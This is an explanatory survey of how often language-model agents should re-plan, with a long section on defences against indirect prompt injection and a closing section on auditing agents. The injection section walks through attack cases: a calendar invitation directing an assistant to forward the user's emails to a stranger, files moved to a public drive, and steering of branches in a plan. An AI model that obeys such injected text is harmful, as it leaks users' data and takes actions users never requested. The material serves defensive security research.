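
A language-model agent's plan for repairing software or booking travel can fail because circumstances change or because the model misjudged them at the start. An agent that rarely re-plans may keep working on a plan that can no longer succeed, while one that re-plans constantly uses more computation and may drop a plan that was working. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They found that performance depended on how fast the environment changed.

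### Four arrangements for one task

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a calendar program that shows some meetings on the wrong day. The agent suspects the code that converts time zones. It plans to write a test that reproduces the bug there, correct the code, and run the program's other tests. But the conversion is correct, and the bug is in the code that loads saved meetings. The new test therefore passes, although the agent expected it to fail.

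If the agent plans once and then executes, it edits the time-zone code anyway and delivers a fix that doesn't work.

If the agent decides what to do at each step, it sees the passing test and immediately looks elsewhere. The widely used ReAct method works this way. The agent has to call the model before every action, and it has no written plan to coordinate its actions.

An agent that re-plans at fixed intervals, such as every five actions, may start on the wrong edit but can correct itself the next time it re-plans.

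An agent that re-plans on a trigger follows its plan until a check gives an unexpected result. Here the trigger is the passing test, and the agent writes a new plan from that point. This works only if the developers or the agent thought to treat a passing test as a warning.

### A rule for fixed intervals

A simple formula shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose each re-plan costs *c*, the plan becomes outdated with probability λ at each step, and every step taken on an outdated plan costs *L*. An agent that re-plans every *n* steps pays *c*/*n* per step for planning. The chance that its plan is outdated rises from near zero just after a re-plan to about λ*n* just before the next, so it averages about λ*n*/2. The average cost per step is therefore about

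*c*/*n* + λ*Ln*/2,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *n* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)).

With *c* = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and *L* = 1, the best interval is 10 steps, which gives a penalty of 0.10 per step. Re-planning every 5 or 20 steps raises the penalty to only 0.125, so a moderate error in the interval matters little. Re-planning at every step raises it to 0.505.

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agent. The formula assumes that plans go out of date at a constant rate, that λ*n* is small, that the agent notices nothing between re-plans, and that every re-plan produces a sound plan. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a re-plan sometimes replaces a good plan with a bad one, the formula understates the downside of re-planning, and the best interval is longer.

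A trigger can do better than any fixed interval. Suppose a check costs *m* per step and detects an outdated plan after one wasted step. The average cost is then about *m* + λ(*c* + *L*), or *m* + 0.015 with the same numbers. The trigger beats the best fixed interval if the check costs less than 0.085 per step and rarely misses a failure.

### Tests of planning frequency

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often language models wrote a plan in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They first tested Llama-3.3-70B without extra training, in 100 games per setting. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan.

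| Model and training | When it plans | Average reward | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
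| 8B, examples then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned every four steps, with a gain of 0.036 over never planning, but it used about 20 times as many tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain. In a second test, where the model had to find its way through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step returned to the point it had just left more often than the other agents did. Paglieri and colleagues take this as a sign that frequent re-planning makes an agent keep reversing its decisions.

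The best planning frequency also depended on the model. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network task when it planned once or not at all. Some of its trouble in Crafter came from confusing the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to put around its own reasoning.

Models told to plan only when necessary usually planned at every step or not at all. The 8B model learned to choose when to plan only after imitating examples that mixed planned and unplanned steps. Even then, a judge model classified 20% of its plans as completed within 15 steps and 41% as replaced for a good reason, while about 39% were neither.

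*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that decides one step at a time with one that starts with a complete plan and revises it only when a tool call fails. The agents answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. The table shows their accuracy on KQA Pro, a set of database questions, and on a version of HotpotQA, where each task combines up to five Wikipedia questions. The token columns show how many times as much input the step-by-step agent read as the agent with a complete plan.

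| Model | KQA Pro, full plan | KQA Pro, step by step | Input tokens | HotpotQA, full plan | HotpotQA, step by step | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 2.7× | 57.2% | 60.4% | 1.4× |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6× | 60.5% | 59.3% | 1.8× |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | 84.8% | 3.7× | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4× |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.8% | 87.0% | 4.7× | 54.5% | 51.9% | 1.9× |

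A step-by-step agent uses more tokens because it rereads its instructions, the tool descriptions and its whole record before every action. Otani and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning has no consistent advantage in accuracy. Qwen is an exception on HotpotQA, where step-by-step planning led by ten points, a difference they found statistically significant.

A full plan suits these tasks because the data stay the same while the agent works, and a failed query is usually easy to detect because it returns nothing. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where an agent has to explore before it can determine what to do.

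*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) gives a robotics example in which more frequent re-planning completed more tasks. A controller pushed a block towards a target, using a learned model of how the block moves. It completed about 34 of 64 tasks when it re-planned at every step, 17 when it re-planned every four steps and 13 when it re-planned every six. Re-planning at every step required 3.8 times as many re-plans as the four-step schedule. λ in the formula is probably high here, because small errors in predicting the block's movement soon make a plan wrong.

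Most of the language models in these comparisons are small or more than a year old. A stronger model may write plans that last longer, or may detect sooner when one has failed, so the best re-planning intervals probably won't transfer to current systems.

### How far ahead to plan

An agent that makes a long plan has to assume things it has not yet seen. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. The agents knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as the connections they had seen. Bolder agents guessed the rest, planned all the way to the coin, and re-planned when a move failed.

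Across three models, the bolder and the cautious agents solved similar numbers of problems. Without hints about the layout, the bolder agents made far more failed moves and saved few model calls. With hints such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8", they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents but still made more failed moves.

Only the bolder agents received the hints, so the saving reflects better information as well as longer plans. The hints were also exactly right on average, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems. The models treated likely connections almost as facts, which would be dangerous if the hints were unreliable. Huang and colleagues recommend long plans when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a familiar website, and short plans when mistakes are hard to undo, as in a laboratory procedure. An agent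 can also start with a long plan and become cautious after a set number of failures. In their tests, one version of this approach reduced failed moves and needed almost as few calls as the bolder agents.

### Choosing a trigger

A good trigger for re-planning lets an agent keep its plan most of the time. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared two ways of supervising three robot-control models. Checking with a larger model every five steps took 57 to 110 calls per episode, while calling it only when progress signals indicated trouble took at most two. After such a call, 34% to 61% of episodes succeeded, depending on the control model. These figures do not show whether checking every five steps would have rescued more episodes.

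In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent interrupted what it was doing to re-plan when its partner acted against its expectations. It earned about as much reward as agents that re-planned every ten steps or whenever another model advised it, but it usually re-planned fewer than ten times per episode, while the others typically re-planned from tens to more than a hundred times.

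### Persisting with a broken plan

An agent that decides what to do at every step may still not change course. In tests by Otani and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash often repeated a failed tool call with the same wording. When the search tool returned only one document, it did this in 67% of HotpotQA tasks when working step by step, but in 14% when it had to write a new plan for all the remaining steps. Otani and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to try another approach when it plans through to the goal than when it chooses only the next action.

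A plan can also make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four models. The agent's standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Each model fixed fewer bugs overall without this plan. But each also fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only without the plan, after repeated runs had ruled out most chance results. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, and it then kept patching the code without passing that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have seen the answer in training.

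*PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tested agents with very large sets of tools, found that the agents often made some progress, then left a workable path and failed to return to it. In many cases they had already found a tool that would have helped, so more search results would not have solved the problem.

An agent's memory can prolong its mistakes. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests personal assistants on unresolved matters that last several days, such as an insurer claiming that a premium is unpaid when the bank has issued a receipt. An assistant may record a wrong interpretation and later fail to act because of it. Reminders sometimes got the assistant to resume a task, but it did not always finish before the deadline.

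An agent that notices an error may still have to undo its effects. *AgentRewind*, a recovery system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves matching copies of the agent's context and working environment, so the agent can return to a point before the mistake and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. The calendar agent could restore the time-zone code this way, but restoring a checkpoint would not recall an email the agent had already sent.

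### Drifting from a sound plan

An agent can also stop following a good plan without deciding to change it. As error messages and file contents accumulate, the original instructions become a small part of what the model reads. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan, unchanged, to their coding agent every five steps, and it fixed more bugs with all four models. Some of the benefit of periodic re-planning may likewise come from reminding the model of its goal, which takes much less computation than writing a new plan.

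Reminders help only if the plan is good. Deleting the reproduction or validation step from the instructions often did more damage than deleting the whole plan. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect, because without the reproduction step the model produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases. Models also benefited from ignoring parts of the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

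*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports a more extreme case of drift in an agent that played interactive puzzle games with an external record of its commitments. When the researchers removed the record, the measured rate of goal abandonment rose from 0% to 100%. Only two runs without the record gave a usable measurement, both in the same game, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

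Making an agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared an inserted prompt that told an agent to commit to its approach with neutral text of the same length. The commitment prompt made the agent's behaviour less variable, but the study found no evidence that it improved accuracy.

### Repairing, restarting and reusing plans

When the user changes the goal, the agent should revise its plan and decide which earlier results are still useful. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, found that language models made this decision unreliably when asked about each result separately. In the method that worked, the model classified the user's change once, and ordinary code then determined which results to keep, patch or discard. Across three test environments, this method cost 43% less than restarting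 and always produced a correct result.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a general theory of this choice. Repair is cheap when little is broken, but its cost rises with the damage, and the patched plan may be worse than a fresh one. A fresh plan usually changes more steps, which inconveniences anyone relying on the old plan. Tewari charges a price σ for each changed step. An agent should keep the repaired plan if

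σ ≥ (Δ + *c*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>P</sub>) / (*D*<sub>P</sub> − *D*<sub>R</sub>),

where Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>P</sub> are the costs of repairing and re-planning, and *D*<sub>R</sub> and *D*<sub>P</sub> are the numbers of steps that each would change.

Suppose that for the trip to Lyon, a repaired itinerary is worth 3 points less than a new one. Repairing takes 1 point of effort and changes two steps, while re-planning takes 2 points and changes eight. Repair is better if each change inconveniences other people by at least (3 + 1 − 2) / (8 − 2), or a third of a point. If re-planning took no effort, this threshold would double to two thirds. If each change caused half a point of inconvenience, the agent would then replace an itinerary that it would previously have repaired.

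The results from Crafter suggest that frequent replanning can be harmful even when it uses no resources, because some new plans are worse than the ones they replace. Tewari concludes that once planning uses no resources, an agent's only reason to keep its plan is the burden that changing it would place on others, but the basic model assumes that a new plan is the best one available.

The number of steps an agent must recheck after a failure also depends on how the steps are linked. If nine steps form a single chain and one fails at random, the agent must recheck five on average, including the failed step. If they form three separate chains of three, the average is two.

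Results from a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, which Tewari summarises, are consistent with the theory. Agents in the benchmark revised travel plans after cancellations and other disruptions. Repair kept 86% to 92% of the itinerary, while re-planning kept 57% to 65%. Re-planning had the higher success rate only when several disruptions occurred at once and the strongest model did the planning.

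Agents can also reuse plans across tasks. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that turns the record of a completed task into a template and stores it under a keyword. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) points out that methods for reusing a model's answers do not carry over directly to plans. For example, two requests to book a room on different days need different bookings but can share the same steps. Reuse reduces the work of making the first plan, but a template may already be out of date when the agent retrieves it. A template from an earlier calendar bug might send the agent straight to the time-zone code, so the agent would still need a check that can reject the plan.

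### When options expire

An agent can also postpone part of its plan. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which information improves over time while some options expire and others remain available. If waiting for better information before choosing a lasting option is expected to help at least as much as the delay hurts, the agent needs to consider only the expiring options now, which include waiting.

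Suppose an agent is booking a trip to Lyon. A discounted fare ends this morning, and at noon the hosts will confirm which of two offices will hold the meeting. Hotels will still have rooms after noon, but will charge €10 more. There is a 20% chance the meeting will move, in which case a hotel booked now would add €80 in taxi fares. Waiting to book the hotel saves 0.2 × €80 = €16 on average and costs €10. The agent should therefore decide about the fare this morning and leave the hotel until the afternoon. If rooms were going to cost €20 more after noon, the agent should book the hotel now as well.

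The researchers tested the rule on a simulated business that ordered stock from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stopped taking orders before an updated sales forecast arrived, but the more expensive one did not. Policies that waited for the update before ordering from the more expensive supplier earned 132.5 more on average than unrestricted policies (95% interval 57 to 213). The unrestricted policies could have learned to wait, but they learned this less well with the same amount of training. When late orders carried a large enough surcharge, always waiting did worse. All these policies were networks trained for the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model could estimate the value of waiting.

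### What carries over from games

Safe re-solving guarantees a limit on how much an opponent can win, but most of these tasks have no opponent, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The lack of an opponent also makes planning from the current situation safer in ordinary work than in poker, unless somebody has planted a misleading document or web page.

Re-planning is less reliable without an exact simulator. Pluribus and Ataraxos could test a move by playing out continuations under the real rules. A language-model agent often has to predict the results of its plan with the same model that wrote it, so thinking for longer may repeat the original mistake, as KataGo's search did when its network misjudged a ring of stones. Running a test or querying a database brings in information from outside the model. Coding agents are closest to the game programs because they can try a change on a copy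 of the software and undo it.

Agents without an opponent can also keep their original choice unless another is clearly better. The Slay the Spire program required a lead of two standard errors before switching, and Hanabi teams did much better when players left their shared policy only for a sizeable expected gain. Tewari's theory similarly supports tolerating a slightly outdated plan when every revision carries a penalty. None of the language-model experiments above tested which margin works best.

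Without a measure of exploitability, developers have to rely on success rates, costs and counts of failed actions. These are averages over the tasks researchers chose, and they give no upper bound on how badly an agent could do on a task designed to mislead it.

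## Is a fixed plan safer when an agent reads untrusted content?

An attacker can often mislead a language-model agent by writing something it will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of web pages, emails and files as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in any part of it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when a third party wrote the text. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the user's computer, and sending an email may be enough.

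### One task with and without a fixed plan

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Suppose the calendar contains a stranger's invitation, and its description includes an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address.

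An agent that decides what to do at each step opens the calendar and then calls the model to choose the next action. The model's input now contains both the user's request and the stranger's sentence. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, the agent searches the inbox and sends what it finds to the stranger, so the stranger has chosen two of the agent's actions.

Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it opens the calendar. It plans to read today's entries and then send one email to John Doe's address, leaving only the body of the email to fill in later. The software that carries out the plan accepts no other calls, so the stranger's sentence in the calendar cannot make the agent search the inbox or add a recipient.

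The stranger can still influence the message body, because the model writes it after reading the calendar. John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a message asking him to approve something. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of plan-then-execute agents, counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call outside the plan or if the attacker corrupts a value that the plan uses. Fixing the calls prevents calls outside the plan, but it doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting those values.

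The less a request specifies, the more values the plan has to leave open. If the user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out the recipients from old emails, and an attacker's email could affect the list. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes the same gap in its own defence, which checks each action against a plan made without seeing outside content. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is intended, but it cannot check the amount or the payee.

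Approved tools can also do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The stricter patterns have a separate model with no tools read the untrusted content, and they limit what that model can pass back. To collect this month's invoices, for example, an agent can start one isolated model per file and accept only a yes or no from each. A hostile file can then do no more than get itself included. Where the agent needs free text, it can use the dual-LLM pattern, in which the planning model refers to the text by a variable name without ever seeing it, and ordinary software inserts the text when it makes the tool call.

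### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) takes the separation further by turning the plan into a computer program. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. For the schedule, the three-line program reads today's calendar, calls a second model to format the result, and emails the formatted text to John Doe. The second model is quarantined, meaning it reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

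An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from. Before each tool call, it checks the labels of the call's inputs against a security policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets the agent create a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted. If the user had asked the assistant to email the schedule to whoever organised the first meeting, the address would be labelled as coming from the calendar, and a policy could block the email. The labels therefore protect some of the values that plan-then-execute leaves unprotected.

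The program is written before any untrusted text arrives, so nothing in an email can add a call to it, even if the quarantined model is fooled. How well the values in those calls are protected depends on the policies. A policy may allow the email to John Doe because his address comes from the user, even though a stranger's text has shaped the body. A policy that blocked sending any text derived from invitations would prevent this, but it would also prevent the assistant from sending the schedule.

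A program can also contain branches, such as paying an invoice today only if it is overdue. An attacker can then trigger the payment by marking a hostile invoice as overdue. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival defence, calls this branch steering. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python weakens the guarantees because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language with limited loops and explicit conditions.

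### What the protection costs

Trident's developers re-tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying a bill from a file. Without any attack, CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while an agent without a defence completed 82.5% and 86.6%. None of the 909 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with either model. Trident's developers are competitors of CaMeL, but they used the policies that CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo.

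Most AgentDojo tasks suit a fixed plan, because the user's request determines the steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to re-plan. Trident's developers use a looser definition and count 20 tasks in which the plan depends on what the agent reads. They therefore wrote 45 new tasks, called ReplanInject, and hid each attack in content that the agent had to read. In 43 of these tasks, that content also determined part of the plan.

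The table gives their results for GPT-4.1 under attack. FIDES is another system that keeps untrusted values away from the planner. In the rows with approvals, a simulated user approved every request, which is the worst case for a defence that relies on user approval.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
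|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident with approvals | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Even when attackers hijacked most of its runs, the undefended agent finished twice as many tasks as CaMeL on ReplanInject. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of its 1,215 runs, counting runs both with and without an attack. In 574 runs, CaMeL's policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information that the program needed.

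Li and colleagues found an even larger loss. Each of their 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks requires re-planning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. Without attacks, undefended agents built on three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks. CaMeL completed none with any model tested. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but this is little evidence of security, since an agent that did nothing would get the same result.

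### Re-planning from limited information

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need to re-plan, because even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. It is hard to let an agent respond to what it finds without also letting whoever wrote the content control how it responds.

The defence Progent has a language model write the agent's permissions and revise them as tool results arrive, so an injection in those results can widen the permissions. When the simulated user approved every revision, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject runs, depending on the model.

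Trident lets untrusted content affect the plan only through answers to closed questions. Suppose the user's manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and some requests, and the user tells the agent to take care of it. The agent cannot know what steps to take until the email has been read.

A policy model first writes the task's permissions from the user's request and the company's standing rules. These permissions allow one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, along with messages to Jane and that vendor. A reading model with no tools then fills in a form stating whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it. The planning model receives these two answers and chooses the next step. It can use the invoice amount and a drafted reply in a tool call but cannot read them.

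If an attacker adds new bank details to the email, the payment still cannot go to the new account, because the permission accepts only an account number from the company's vendor records. But the attacker could misstate the amount, up to the $5,000 cap, or get the agent to pay the wrong one of the three vendors.

The answers to the form also limit how far the attacker can steer the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among three vendors carries log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together they allow 2<sup>2.58</sup>, or six, combinations. *Trident* proves that if the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can select among at most

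2<sup>β + σ</sup>

sequences of visible actions, where β is the limit on bits from answers and σ is the limit on bits from feedback, such as whether a call succeeded. When both limits are zero, only one sequence is possible, and the agent in effect has a fixed plan. Each additional bit doubles the number of plans the attacker might choose from.

In practice the limits are too high to provide much safety by themselves. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The developers set the limits so high that no run reached them, and they attribute the low attack rates to the sealed values, the permissions and review by the user. No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the developers assumed that the user rejected every request that named the attacker's target. The strongest attack designed against Trident succeeded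 in 10.0% of runs when the user approved everything.

Trident still does poorly on the tasks that most need re-planning. It completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs when the content determined which actions to take and how many. Some requests leave no basis for a defence. If the user only tells the agent to follow the instructions in Jane's email, an attacker's instruction in that email looks just like one from Jane.

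In *Kaer* (2026), which coordinates several agents, the planner receives only which of a set of conditions an agent has reported, and the system accepts a repaired plan only if it satisfies the original security policies or the user authorises an exception. *ActGuard* (2026) lets the agent read everything but has it predict, before it sees each result, which tools it might need next. The next audit examines a call to any other tool as a possible sign of injection. This design can handle more tasks than a fixed plan, but the agent can still call tools it did not predict, so the protection depends on the audit.

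### The case for training models to resist

Developers who rely on training can argue that these restrictions are becoming less necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without added defences, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent on that benchmark, yet it nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Li and colleagues also found that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, offered the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks of the defences they tested. It completed 55% of their tasks when it was not under attack, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded.

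Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of the time when hidden in content.

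Training may not be the only reason attacks fail. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them.

An attacker who sends the same text to thousands of agents can succeed even when the average success rate is low. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 85% chance of at least one success. Success rates also vary with the attacker and the benchmark. OpenAI found that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. No AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, but 12.9% of attacks did on ReplanInject, where many injections read like a natural part of the task.

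Willison (2026), a software developer who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and had written rules against acting on the content of emails. He reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If we treat the attempts as independent, we can be 95% confident that similar attempts would succeed less than 0.05% of the time. Willison credits the laboratories' training but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Similarly, the Go program KataGo held up against ordinary opponents for years before researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

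Training and fixed plans also protect against different failures. A fixed plan does not protect the body of the email to John Doe, but a well-trained model is less likely to corrupt it. If the model is fooled anyway, the plan still prevents it from searching the inbox. Training may be enough for an agent that can do little more than summarise public web pages, but if an agent can transfer money, a fixed plan may be worth using even though it rules out some tasks.

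### Why poker points the other way

An email assistant becomes easier to exploit when it works out a new response to what it reads, whereas poker programs became much harder to exploit when they did this for unforeseen bets instead of relying on fixed responses.

The two cases differ in who controls the information used to re-plan. A poker opponent chooses the size of a bet but doesn't set the rules, the payoffs or the program's estimates of what its hands are worth. A bet of $150 cannot give the program a new goal or make it reveal its cards. The program is also built to treat the bet as an opponent's move, and a sound re-solve finds a reply that holds up whatever the opponent's reasons were.

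A single email can supply facts, the available options and an apparent instruction, and the model may not detect that any of them is adversarial. The stranger who wrote the calendar invitation could therefore influence the agent in a way that poker players cannot influence Pluribus, the poker program.

Poker programs go wrong when they rely on something the opponent controls. Unsafe re-solving, for example, relies on the opponent's earlier moves, and the resolving gadget removes that reliance. Trident's closed questions make a similar correction by reducing an email to one value from a list that the agent's designers can check in advance, which makes it more like a bet in poker.

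The source of new information therefore matters more than how often an agent re-plans. The assistant can safely reconsider its plan when the user changes the request or when its own clock shows that the meeting has passed. It should be more suspicious of an error message from a web page, because an attacker may have written the advice on how to fix the error.

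## What can overseers predict, test and approve when an agent re-plans?

An employer who has an agent handle the trip to Lyon may want to predict the agent's next action, the range of actions it could take, or the outcome. Making one of these easier to predict can make another harder to predict.

If the agent must follow its plan, the employer knows it will try to buy a seat on the 8:10 train. Suppose that train sells out one day in ten, and an agent that can re-plan finds another way to arrive on time on nine out of ten of those days. The fixed plan succeeds 90% of the time and the re-planning agent 99%, but the employer cannot predict which train the re-planning agent will choose. A spending limit and a list of approved booking sites would restrict what either agent could do, but would not determine its next action.

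The kinds of action that current language-model agents take seem easier to predict than the order of those actions or whether the agent will complete the task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, covering general research questions and simulated customer service. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order, and they often passed a task in one run and failed it in another.

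Rabanser and colleagues measure how predictable an agent's outcome on a task is by calculating (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1, so the score does not measure ability. An agent that passes half its runs scores 0, and one that passes four out of five scores only 0.36.

### Random choices that an auditor can reproduce

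Randomness makes an action hard to predict, but an auditor can still check it afterwards. Suppose a poker program calls a certain bet with probability 0.7 and otherwise folds. To decide, it draws a number between 0 and 1 from a random number generator, which starts from a secret number called a seed, and calls if the result is below 0.7. An opponent who has a full copy of the strategy but not the seed knows only that the program calls 70% of the time. If the program draws 0.62 and calls, an auditor who has the seed and a log of the hand can recompute the probabilities, generate the same 0.62 and confirm that the program should have called.

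The seed has to stay secret while the program is using it, because an opponent who had it could predict every bluff. The auditor also needs to know that the developers didn't pick a convenient seed afterwards. The developers can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before play and revealing the seed later, so anyone can check that the two match.

For a program that searches, the log must also record how much of the search it completed. A search limited to five seconds completes fewer steps on a busy computer, so it may choose a different action from the same seed. Exact replay is still possible, and the Hanabi teams in joint search relied on it, but it takes as much computation as the original search.

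Language-model agents are harder to replay. The auditor needs saved copies of every web page and tool result, because the originals may have changed. The model may also respond differently to the same input. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it, and repeated runs still differed. They name rounding as one cause. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

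Reusing a random seed may not reproduce a decision by a model that runs on a provider's servers. Developers can instead save the text the model produced and replay the agent's actions from it. The replay shows what the agent did, but it doesn't confirm that the approved model would have produced that text.

A policy can also be repeatable but too large to inspect. Cepheus's stored strategy for limit hold'em covers about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and checking one per second would take a person more than nine million years. A neural network takes up less space, but reading its weights reveals little about how it will act. The Go program KataGo had been public for years before anyone discovered that it misjudged rings of stones.

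### What a test establishes

Testing a fixed policy gives evidence about the same rule that will run after deployment. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test tasks without a serious error. An agent with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>), so the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar tasks is below 1%. They learn much less about how the agent would handle unfamiliar tasks, or an attacker looking for a situation the tests missed.

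When an agent re-plans, its behaviour also depends on how much computation it may use, which tools it has and what those tools return. Each combination is in effect a different policy. KataGo, for example, usually beat one adversary when it searched longer but usually lost when it searched less, so a developer who tested only the longer search would have had no warning of those losses.

The effect of a larger budget varies greatly between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average improvement over the score at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range.

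| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
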